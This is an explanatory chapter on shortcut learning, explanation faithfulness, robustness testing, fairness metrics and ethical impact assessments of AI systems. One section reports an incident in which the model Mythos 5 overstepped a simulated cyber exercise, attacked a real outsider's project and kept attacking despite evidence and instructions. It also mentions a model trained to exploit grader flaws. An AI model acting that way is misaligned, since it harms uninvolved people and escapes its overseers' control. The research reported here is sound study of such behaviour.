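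Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test images, and it scored 0.861. Their network scored much lower when they tested it on each hospital's images separately (0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH), because knowing the hospital no longer helped.

They then built training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When almost all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the same-hospital AUROC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUROC fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the images there included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but a stronger shortcut clearly raised the same-hospital score without making the network any better at finding pneumonia elsewhere.

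In this study, the explanations came last and described a different network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to recognise which hospital an image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. This shows that the token can be used to identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. The hospital-recognition network could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough for the network to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

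When a test removes one cue, a fall in performance is good evidence that the model uses that cue, but a pass may only mean that the same information is available elsewhere. If covering the scanner mark had made no difference, for example, the X-ray model might still have recognised the portable scanner from the contrast or the edges of the image.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), the explanation came first. The researchers compared two image classifiers on a standard set of 9,963 photographs, one a deep neural network and the other based on an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both scored well on horses, but heat maps for the older classifier highlighted the bottom left corner of some pictures, where a small tag named the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Cutting out the tag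 greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" score but barely changed the neural network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The ordinary test had missed the older classifier's reliance on the tag because the test pictures had the same tags.

The neural network had a shortcut of its own, which the researchers missed when they checked its heat maps by eye. They found it with software that grouped similar heat maps across the whole data set. One group of aeroplane pictures stood out because the network was using the padding the researchers had added to make the pictures square. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed considerably.

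DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied both explanations and robustness tests to the same networks. They trained the networks on data assembled in a way that was common early in the pandemic, with X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. Any difference between the collections, such as the style of the left and right markers, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

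Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers, the image edges and the position of the shoulders. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the first image by about 280 and multiplied those for the second by about a million. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, none had a larger effect on the first image, and only four did on the second.

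DeGrave and colleagues also found a weakness in testing at new hospitals. Some shortcuts, such as how the patient was positioned, worked there too, so part of the remaining performance may have had nothing to do with the disease. They concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their results support using explanations to look for shortcuts, but the markers were visible, and poor results at new hospitals had already given them a reason to be suspicious.

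### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An engineer who doesn't know that anything is wrong has a harder job. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, so that they knew what the right explanation would be. They used a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as cues. To check that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the model had put in another class. They accepted the model as a shortcut model only if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the cue, and as a sound model only if fewer than 10% did. They then judged the explanations against the results of this robustness test.

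Four feature attribution methods highlighted the tag when it was present and the model used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model ignored it. Compared with an ideal map that showed only the tag, maps from the shortcut model for hand X-rays scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while maps from a sound model scored between 0.46 and 0.61. Guided Backpropagation, whose sharp pictures had done badly in the 2018 randomisation checks, was the best at finding the tag but also gave the most false alarms. All four methods did poorly on the blur, which isn't an object that a map can highlight.

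The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a model with a shortcut, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and had no warning about shortcuts. Each of three kinds of explanation lowered it to 3, which is an improvement but still only the middle of the scale. One of the three also lowered the rating of a sound model to 3. Among people who had been warned, only one method lowered the median to 2. It measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names, so somebody has to think of the concept first.

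These results can be read less pessimistically. On hand X-rays without the tag, maps from the shortcut model and the sound model were only weakly similar for three of the four attribution methods, so the shortcut had left some trace. An engineer with only one model, and so nothing to compare it with, would probably not notice. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can help to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the padding by eye but later found it with software, which also suggests that explanations can help to reveal unknown shortcuts.

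More recent work on language models is also somewhat encouraging. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that grade its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and search its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask it questions, did not. However, unlike the engineer with the X-ray model, all four teams knew that there was something to find.

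Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train the system itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each use a single cue, such as image sharpness. If one of these models can tell COVID-19 images from the others, a system trained on the same data could use that cue as a shortcut. The models found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in one COVID-19 data set and none in three others. This check doesn't need an explanation, but it covers only the cues that developers choose to test.

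### Replaying an incident with a language model

The first explanation to test in a language model is often the model's own written reasoning. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network with internet access. The model went beyond the exercise and attacked a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI (2026) reported that the attack caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs, all without the safeguards that the company applies to generally released models.

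Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". This suggested a fairly innocent explanation, that it attacked them because it took them for part of the simulation. If so, telling it they were real should have stopped the attacks.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by restarting the task just before the attack, using a summary of the model's earlier work. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. They also questioned the model directly. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all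 16.

Robustness was a bad sign here, because the behaviour persisted after a change that should have stopped it. Lack of information cannot explain that. The model may still have treated the maintainer as simulated while it worked, but if so, its view did not depend on the evidence as the innocent explanation requires. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of finishing the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than the other models they compared, and every invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

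An explicit instruction worked better than facts. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is far too often, but the instruction usually stopped behaviour that the facts had not changed. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and GPT-5.5 in none. When Opus 5 held back, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly described practical obstacles. If both accounts are accurate, GPT-5.5 is more likely to attack when the obstacles are smaller, although its attack rate makes it look at least as safe as Opus 5. In that case, the next test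 should remove some of the obstacles. Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5 but also suspected more often that they were in a test of their conduct, which may partly explain their lower rates.

### Explanations that change when the output does not

Robustness tests can also be applied to explanations. The tester changes the input slightly, confirms that the output stays the same, and measures how much the explanation changes. For example, if an attribution method ranks 100 regions of an X-ray, the tester can count how many of the top ten remain there after the change, and set a minimum for that number.

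*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits. The network's predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably, especially those from LIME. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for the worst case and found that changes too small for people to see could move the area highlighted by an explanation to a different part of a photograph without changing the predicted label. They point out that this matters if a doctor uses the highlighted area to decide where to take a biopsy. Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated, so an auditor should not rely only on those a supplier provides.

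An unstable explanation can still be correct. Suppose a model's score is the larger of two features, x₁ and x₂. At x₁ = 0.51 and x₂ = 0.50, the score is 0.51 and a simple gradient attributes it entirely to x₁. If the two values are swapped, the score stays the same but the gradient attributes it entirely to x₂. Both explanations correctly describe how the score responds to a small change in the features. Ghorbani and colleagues give a similar reason for the instability of explanations of real networks, whose scores can respond to quite different features at two almost identical images.

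Stability is also easy to achieve without faithfulness. A program that highlighted the middle of the left lung on every X-ray would be stable but reveal nothing about the model. Still, an explanation that changes with a little noise is a poor guide to where a radiologist should look, even if it is faithful each time.

### Robust training and sensible explanations

Developers can make a network more robust by training it on adversarial examples. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues found that this training also changes the network's explanations. Gradient maps for ordinary networks looked like noise to people, while those for the robust networks followed the edges and outlines of objects.

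"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" uses a simple mathematical model to show why robust training might change what a network relies on. Suppose one strong feature agrees with the right answer 95% of the time, while 900 faint features each have an average of 0.1 in the direction of the right answer and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the faint features has a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033, so it points the right way with probability Φ(0.1/0.033) = Φ(3), or 99.9%. An ordinary model will therefore rely on the faint features. But an attacker who can shift each of them by 0.2 can move their average from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes the model almost always wrong. Robust training pushes the model towards the strong feature, which is too large for such a shift to reverse. The model's accuracy on unaltered data falls to about 95%, and its explanation becomes much simpler.

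Tsipras and colleagues calculated the gradient in the same way for both kinds of network, so the maps differ because the networks differ, and the noisy map is as faithful to its network as the clearer map is to the other. Ilyas and colleagues gave another reason not to dismiss noisy maps in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They showed that networks can classify ordinary pictures using patterns that people don't notice, and a map that looks sensible to a person could leave out those patterns.

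A sensible heat map is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, and robust training doesn't guarantee a sensible model. The scanner mark has such high contrast that an adversary limited to tiny changes in each pixel could not erase it, so a robustly trained X-ray model might rely on it even more than before. Even if the model's heat map cleanly outlined the lungs instead, the developers would still need to cover the mark and count how many X-rays the model flags.

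## What an ethical assessment asks and how it is done

Suppose the developers retrain the X-ray model to ignore the scanner mark, and it then passes its robustness tests and has faithful explanations. The hospital still has to decide whether to use it to order the queue. An ethical assessment informs that decision, but assessors can answer only some of its questions by measurement.

### Effects, concepts and justification

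The questions fall into three layers, which need different kinds of answer.

| Layer | Question about the X-ray queue | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable effects | Does the model miss more women than men, and how long do they wait? | Tests and hospital records |
| Contested concepts | Does the queue treat both groups fairly? | An agreed definition of fairness, then a measurement |
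| Justification | Should software order the queue at all, and who answers for a death in it? | Reasons, and somebody with the authority to decide |

Measuring effects is much like ordinary testing. The hospital can count missed patients by sex or age, time how long they wait, and measure how much electricity the system uses. If each image used 2 watt-hours, 100,000 images a year would use 200 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a fridge does.

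Such numbers often measure harm only indirectly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition model whose predictive quality differs by no more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. That figure measures the quality of the service, but not what happens to people the system keeps misidentifying.

Autonomy is harder because people disagree about what it means. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher et al., 2024) distinguishes human agency, broadly the idea that people should control the important parts of their lives, from human oversight, which means somebody supervises the system and can intervene. The hospital could provide oversight by giving radiologists a button that reorders the queue. But if they press it for only 2% of patients, they may agree with the model or have stopped paying attention. The hospital has to decide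 what good oversight would look like before it can judge whether the 2% is a good or bad sign.

Whether using the system is justified depends as much on the alternatives as on the system itself. The hospital could spend the same money on another radiologist, or keep reading images in order of arrival. It also matters who makes that choice and whether patients have a say in it. If a patient dies waiting, the supplier, the hospital and the radiologist may each blame one of the others unless someone has decided in advance who is responsible.

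A supplier who shows that a model misses the same share of men as of women has described one of the model's effects. This also settles whether the model is fair, but only for people who define fairness as equal miss rates. It does not settle whether software should rank patients.

### Two definitions of fairness that conflict

A fairness metric compares a system's outputs or errors across groups of people. One common criterion, equal false-positive rates, requires the system to flag the same share of people in each group who do not have the condition it is meant to detect. Another, equal predictive value, requires that the same share of flagged people in each group have the condition.

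Both criteria sound reasonable, but in 2016 they led to a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool US courts have used to predict rearrest. Journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had wrongly rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that both sides could be correct, because the two criteria generally conflict when groups differ in their base rate, which here is the share of defendants who are rearrested.

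To see why, let p be the base rate, PPV the predictive value of a flag and FNR the share of true cases that the system misses. In a group of N people, the system correctly flags

TP = p(1 − FNR)N

A share PPV of all flags is correct, so the number of false alarms is

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

There are (1 − p)N people without the condition. Dividing FP by that number gives the false-positive rate:

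FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only p/(1 − p) can differ in the formula, so the group with the higher base rate has the higher false-positive rate.

Suppose the X-ray model has a sensitivity of 90% and a predictive value of 50% in each of two groups of 10,000 patients. Urgent cases make up 10% of group A and 20% of group B, perhaps because group B's patients are older.

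| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Urgent patients flagged | 900 | 1,800 |
| Non-urgent patients flagged | 900 | 1,800 |
| Predictive value | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 900/9,000 = 10% | 1,800/8,000 = 22.5% |

The developers could try to reduce the false alarms in group B to 800, which would lower its false-positive rate to 10%. But with sensitivity still at 90%, the predictive value in group B would rise to 1,800/2,600, or 69%, so a flag would mean something different for each group. They could equalise both the false-positive rate and the predictive value by also letting sensitivity in group B fall to 40%. The model would then flag 800 urgent and 800 non-urgent patients in that group, but it would miss 1,200 urgent patients instead of 200. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model raises no false alarms, and neither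 is likely in a hospital.

Testing can fill in every cell of this table, but it cannot determine which row should be equal, because that depends on how a flag affects people. In the X-ray queue, a false alarm does the flagged patient almost no harm and may even get them seen sooner, so the hospital might care more about missed patients and about flags having the same meaning for everyone. In court, a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have been rearrested, which makes unequal false-positive rates much harder to accept.

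Some philosophers deny that unequal rates are unfair in themselves. Brian Hedden (2021) imagines people who each hold a coin with a known bias, and a program that predicts heads for any coin more likely than not to land heads. The program uses all the relevant information and treats everybody alike. But if the people are in two rooms with different mixtures of coins, its false-positive rates and predictive values can differ between the rooms, even though nobody seems to have been wronged. The example is less convincing as a guide to courts, because the coins' biases are simply given, while a difference in arrest rates may reflect where the police patrol. In that case, the base rate itself is part of the dispute.

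### The ALTAI self-assessment

The final version of the European expert group's checklist, AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), leaves the choice of fairness definition to the organisation that fills it in. Its questions include whether the team considered other definitions before choosing its own and whether it consulted the affected communities about the right one.

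An organisation should begin with a separate assessment of fundamental rights, covering discrimination, children's rights, data protection and freedom of expression. It then gathers a team, which might include developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. The team works through questions on the seven requirements, leaving out those that do not apply and adding others its sector needs. An online version of the questions produces a chart of the answers and some recommendations.

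The questions cover all three layers. Some concern energy use and carbon emissions, others concern overreliance, and the guidance on oversight includes the option of not using AI in a particular situation. For the X-ray queue, the question on de-skilling might be the most useful, since a hospital could easily overlook what happens to young radiologists who never learn to spot urgent images themselves.

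The result is a self-assessment by the organisation. AI HLEG set no pass mark and said explicitly that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. Its examples of who might join the team do not include patients, although in a later question it encourages organisations to involve the widest possible range of people in the design.

### Impact assessments

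An impact assessment is a written forecast of a system's effects on people, with measures to reduce harm. It follows the example of environmental law, in particular the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which required federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is an international standard for AI impact assessments (ISO/IEC, 2025). An organisation following it first decides what the assessment will cover and who is responsible for it, and sets thresholds for sensitive uses. The assessors describe the system, its data, its models and where it will operate. They identify the people it affects, then set out the foreseeable benefits and harms, including harms from failures and misuse, and the measures for dealing with them. The organisation analyses the results, records them, sends them for approval and keeps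 them under review.

Contributors can include researchers, security staff, lawyers and labour representatives, according to the final draft of January 2025. In that draft, ISO/IEC also suggested a shorter assessment to determine which systems need a full one, and recommended considering a reassessment when the data, performance, users or operating environment change. Moving the X-ray model to the second hospital would be such a change, and the reassessment should come first. But the standard is guidance and each organisation sets its own thresholds, so two hospitals could follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

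Article 27 of the EU's AI Act makes a fundamental rights impact assessment compulsory for some deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk system. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page covers public bodies and private providers of public services, for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. It also covers anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. As with Article 86, this probably leaves out the X-ray queue but includes emergency triage. A public hospital that used a model to decide which emergency patients doctors see first would have to describe:

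- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The hospital would do this before first use, notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the information when it changes. None of the six items requires a comparison with alternatives, and the article does not require the authority's approval before the system is used. The assessment could therefore be complete even if the authority read it and thought the system was a bad idea. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, also question whether the model protects people adequately, and argue that AI can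 affect more than the 23 rights the Act identifies.

This duty has not yet taken effect. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and deployers now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission published the draft template on 16 November 2026. It is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and looking for deployers to try the template on their own systems.

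Assessors also need a way to express how serious each risk is. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) develops a method for EU-funded research projects. The method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). Averaging could hide a serious risk. If a system posed the lowest risk, 1, to nine rights and the highest, 4, to a tenth, its average would be only 1.3.

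Canada's federal government uses a numerical score, which it calculates through its Algorithmic Impact Assessment. *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the assessment covers six risk areas and two mitigation areas. The score places a system at one of four impact levels, each with its own duties. At the upper two levels, a person has to make the final decision. Reducing the answers to a single number loses information, but they lead to duties that the agency cannot simply ignore.

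### Ethics-based auditing

In an impact assessment, the organisation that wants to use a system usually forecasts the system's effects. An ethics-based audit checks whether an organisation or a system follows stated moral principles in practice. The auditors, who may be employees or outsiders, agree on the principles and scope, examine documents and test results, interview staff, and report where practice falls short.

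Jakob Mökander, Luciano Floridi and colleagues developed this approach and followed an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca for a year. The main difficulties were organisational: applying the same standards across independent departments, deciding which systems the audit should cover, and getting people to change how they worked. Measuring outcomes was also difficult.

Teixeira and colleagues automated part of the work with a dashboard that shows fairness, explainability, robustness and other results side by side, and tried it on German credit data and on news reports about the war in Ukraine. A dashboard like this helps auditors notice when improving one result worsens another, but they still have to judge which result matters more.

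An audit can also go out of date quickly. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) points out that in hiring, a change of model, prompt, interface or screening rule can alter the behaviour on which an employer based its decision. It recommends that employers agree in advance which changes will trigger a reassessment.

### Z-Inspection and the Copenhagen emergency line

Z-Inspection, a three-phase process that Roberto Zicari and colleagues published in 2021, relies more on discussion between experts. During set-up, the team checks for conflicts of interest, confirms that it can legally carry out the assessment, and agrees on what the assessment will cover. In the assessment phase, team members work through realistic scenarios of the system in use. They write down possible problems, look for evidence, and match each problem to the European group's principles and requirements. In the last phase, they discuss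 conflicts between values, such as accuracy and privacy, and make recommendations. A better design would resolve some of these conflicts by serving both values, but for the rest the team can only explain what each option would sacrifice.

In one published case, an independent team assessed software that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a likely cardiac arrest. The team included philosophers, social scientists, policy makers, and technical, legal and medical experts. They considered whether the software would work as well for callers with a foreign accent, and whether dispatchers would act on an alert without an explanation.

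The second concern was well founded. In an earlier study of recorded calls, the software recognised 84.1% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 72.5%. But in a randomised trial published in 2021, dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.1%, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, and the difference was not statistically significant. The team's discussion could identify dispatchers' reactions as something to investigate, which a test of the software alone would have missed, although it could not have produced these figures.

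### Objections to ethical assessment

Critics often say that checklists become a formality, and the Dutch government's experience offers some support for this. In 2023, public bodies tried out its Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment in fifteen pilots, described by Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) in *FRAIA in action*. Participants did not always know when an answer was good enough, and there was concern that organisations would treat the assessment as a "checkbox". Participants also found it slow and struggled to involve everyone who was needed. But those who had been sceptical were always pleasantly surprised, mostly by what they learned from colleagues in other roles. The participants were volunteers with expert guidance, so a compulsory assessment may achieve less.

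Safety checklists have had mixed results in surgery. In 2009, a study in eight hospitals around the world found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after surgeons adopted one. After Ontario required hospitals to use such checklists, a study of 101 hospitals there found only a small change, from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant. The studies differed in many ways, but one plausible reason for the different results is that teams who have to complete a checklist do not always use it to check anything. This supports adding independent moderators, as Straatman and colleagues recommend, more than it supports abolishing checklists.

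Another objection is that principles do not settle cases. The principle "be fair", for example, does not help a hospital choose between the two fairness criteria above. Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that the resemblance between AI ethics and medical ethics is misleading, because doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long professional experience of applying principles, and have established ways of holding each other to account. AI developers mostly have none of these.

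Defenders of ethical principles can reply that principles are meant to identify what needs a decision, and that judges also apply vague principles such as proportionality. But judges publish their reasons, follow earlier cases and face appeals. Ethical assessments would be more useful if assessors did something similar, so that a hospital could see how an earlier one resolved the same conflict and why.

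The most serious objection to many AI systems is that they do not work. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst argued that people debating whether a system is ethical often assume it works as its supplier claims. They described systems given impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face, as well as engineering mistakes, failures under new conditions and exaggerated marketing. Discussing the dignity or autonomy of people affected by a system that does not work can help the supplier by making the product seem more powerful than it is.

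Hundreds of US hospitals used a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before researchers at one of them reported in 2021 that it had missed 67% of patients with sepsis. An ethics committee that checked only whether the model's alerts were fair to different groups could have failed to discover that they were poor for everyone.

An ethical assessment does not always have to establish first that a system works, because someone may object to the purpose it is meant to achieve. A government that rejects social scoring, for example, does not need to test how accurately a system does it. But if the argument for using a system depends on its benefits, as it does for the X-ray model, assessors should ask for evidence of those benefits before weighing them against anything else.

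That evidence is often missing. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) says that field experiments on automated decision systems are still at an early stage and that few are of high quality. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) notes that researchers in different disciplines study predictions, decisions and outcomes separately. It recommends estimating a system's effect by comparing the decisions people make with and without it. The Copenhagen trial made this comparison, which showed that accurate software does not necessarily improve recognition.

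### Whether assessments change what gets built

Researchers could test impact assessments in the same way, by comparing similar projects with and without an assessment and recording which projects the developers changed or dropped. The recent evidence is much more limited, and the most informative example is a single case from California.

In July 2023, San José's city council told staff to evaluate software that detects objects on the street. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle, and companies used the images to train systems to recognise potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe the assessment that their organisation, Data & Society, carried out with local groups. Many residents feared that the city would use the software to punish homeless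 people instead of helping them find housing.

While the assessment was under way, *The Guardian* published a front-page article about the pilot that raised many of the same concerns. After the public reaction, the city dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from its aims and concentrated on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. Young and Kneese conclude that the article did more than the assessment to make the city act. Their view is somewhat credible because they had reason to emphasise their own work. The assessment may still have influenced the choice of road safety, although it is impossible to know whether officials would have chosen it anyway.

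Young and Kneese attribute the weakness to the fact that impact assessments rarely oblige anyone to act on the findings. They recommend reporting directly to senior decision-makers and holding sessions in public. City officials told them that an earlier or more public assessment could have answered some of the article's concerns. However, publicity can make developers less willing to cooperate, and assessors usually need their cooperation to see the system at all.

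Timing is another likely reason. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review not specific to AI, found several studies in which officials carried out assessments after they had made the key decisions. By then a project has a budget, a contract and people whose careers depend on it. Amsterdam did abandon a welfare-fraud model at a late stage, but only after a disappointing pilot, so testing was a major reason for that decision.

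*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law article that first appeared in 2019, proposes a stronger kind of assessment, inspired partly by California's environmental law. It would commit the organisation to preventing discrimination as well as studying it, and would require it to explain why it preferred its design to the alternatives. The second requirement seems especially valuable because a hospital, for example, would have to consider hiring another radiologist before it could explain in writing why it chose software instead.

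Some opinions are more favourable. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* draws on a trial in UK healthcare and calls impact assessments a useful tool for accountability. An interviewee in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* said that the quality of Canada's assessments had improved over five years. Neither opinion proves that the systems themselves changed. Article 27 could eventually provide better evidence, because authorities will receive many assessments in the same format, but only if someone also records what deployers had planned before they filled in the template.

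### What an ethical assessment can and cannot answer

For the X-ray queue, an ethical assessment can establish who the 100 missed patients are likely to be, whether staff can move them forward, how they can complain and who is responsible if one of them dies. It can show that the hospital never considered a cheaper or safer alternative. It can also include people otherwise left out of the decision, such as patients who would accept a longer average wait if guaranteed that a radiologist will read every image the same day.

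People may still disagree after the assessment. One person may think helping 900 urgent patients sooner justifies making 100 others wait behind false alarms, while another thinks the hospital should not impose that wait on anyone. A good assessment makes the disagreement more precise, but someone with authority still has to resolve it, and the people affected need some reason to accept that authority.

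An ethical assessment also cannot establish the facts it relies on. The forecast of 100 missed patients comes from the first hospital's test, and on scanner C the number was more than twice as high. If the assessors recommend that no urgent patient wait more than an hour, the hospital will have to test whether the queue meets that limit with its own scanners, patients and staff.

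## Value judgements inside a robustness test

In a robustness test, the tester has to choose a target, a set of changes, a tolerance and a way to combine the results for different people into one figure. Each choice puts some people's interests ahead of others', even when the tester makes it for technical reasons.

### A pass that hides a failing group

The hospital tests the X-ray model on blurred images with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 86%, so the model passes. In this invented example, patients aged 80 or over make up 20% of the urgent cases, and the model found 90% of urgent cases in both age groups before the blurring. The tester now splits the results by age:

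| | Under 80 | 80 or over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Missed on sharp images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Missed on blurred images | 88 | 52 | 140 |
| Sensitivity on blurred images | 89% | 74% | 86% |

Of the 40 additional missed patients, 32 are in the older group, whose sensitivity falls by 16 points. If the tester weights the two age groups equally instead of weighting every patient equally, average sensitivity is 81.5% and the model fails. It also fails if each group must stay within the tolerance.

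Small groups are the easiest to overlook. If a group has a share w of the urgent cases and nobody else's results change, overall sensitivity falls by w times the fall in the group's sensitivity. For a group with 5% of the urgent cases, sensitivity could drop from 90% to zero and overall sensitivity would fall by only 4.5 percentage points.

Averaging over patients is still defensible, because it counts every missed patient equally. A second model might have a sensitivity of 85% on blurred images in both groups. It would stay within the tolerance for everyone but miss 150 patients instead of 140. If the hospital chose it, 22 fewer older patients would be missed and 32 more younger ones, and the hospital could not determine by further testing whether that is right.

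### Choosing the errors and the changes

The choice of target can determine whether a test reveals a gap between groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared race groups in 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model showed a significant racial difference in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks images. But each model applied one threshold to everybody, and at that threshold the false-positive rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding.

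Some errors also matter more to the buyer than to the people the system judges. Tamponi and colleagues write that a shop may tolerate false alerts from a shoplifter detector if it catches most shoplifters. But the customers the shop wrongly stops would probably choose a different target.

The range of changes in a robustness test can also leave people out. Kriston, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles*, report that the standardised dummies used in vehicle tests lack the features of different social groups, and that there are too few data to assess whether such vehicles are fair. Varying the speed and the weather in these tests would not show how a vehicle responds to a pedestrian whose size or way of moving no dummy reproduces.

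Freiesleben and Grote say that the tolerance should be lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Few people would disagree, but a hospital would still have to decide whether 5 points is low enough.

### Unequal robustness in image models

A model can be equally accurate for two groups but much easier to fool for one of them. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley et al., 2020) calls this "robustness bias". In its illustration, a classifier is right about every example, but an attacker who can alter each input only up to a fixed limit can change the answer for 70% of one group and 30% of the other.

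To measure the bias, they calculated the share of each group's images that a model classified correctly and that lay further than a distance τ from its decision boundary. They estimated that distance using attacks, which give an upper bound, and randomised smoothing, which gives a lower bound. They tested five standard networks that classified photographs of faces by age. Classifications of faces labelled Black tended to be less robust in all five.

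The choice of measuring tool affects the result. The researchers checked both attacks and smoothing against a simple model whose distances they could calculate exactly, using 151 groups of images defined by category or by a personal attribute. Attacks got the direction of the gap right for 125 groups, and smoothing did so for 101.

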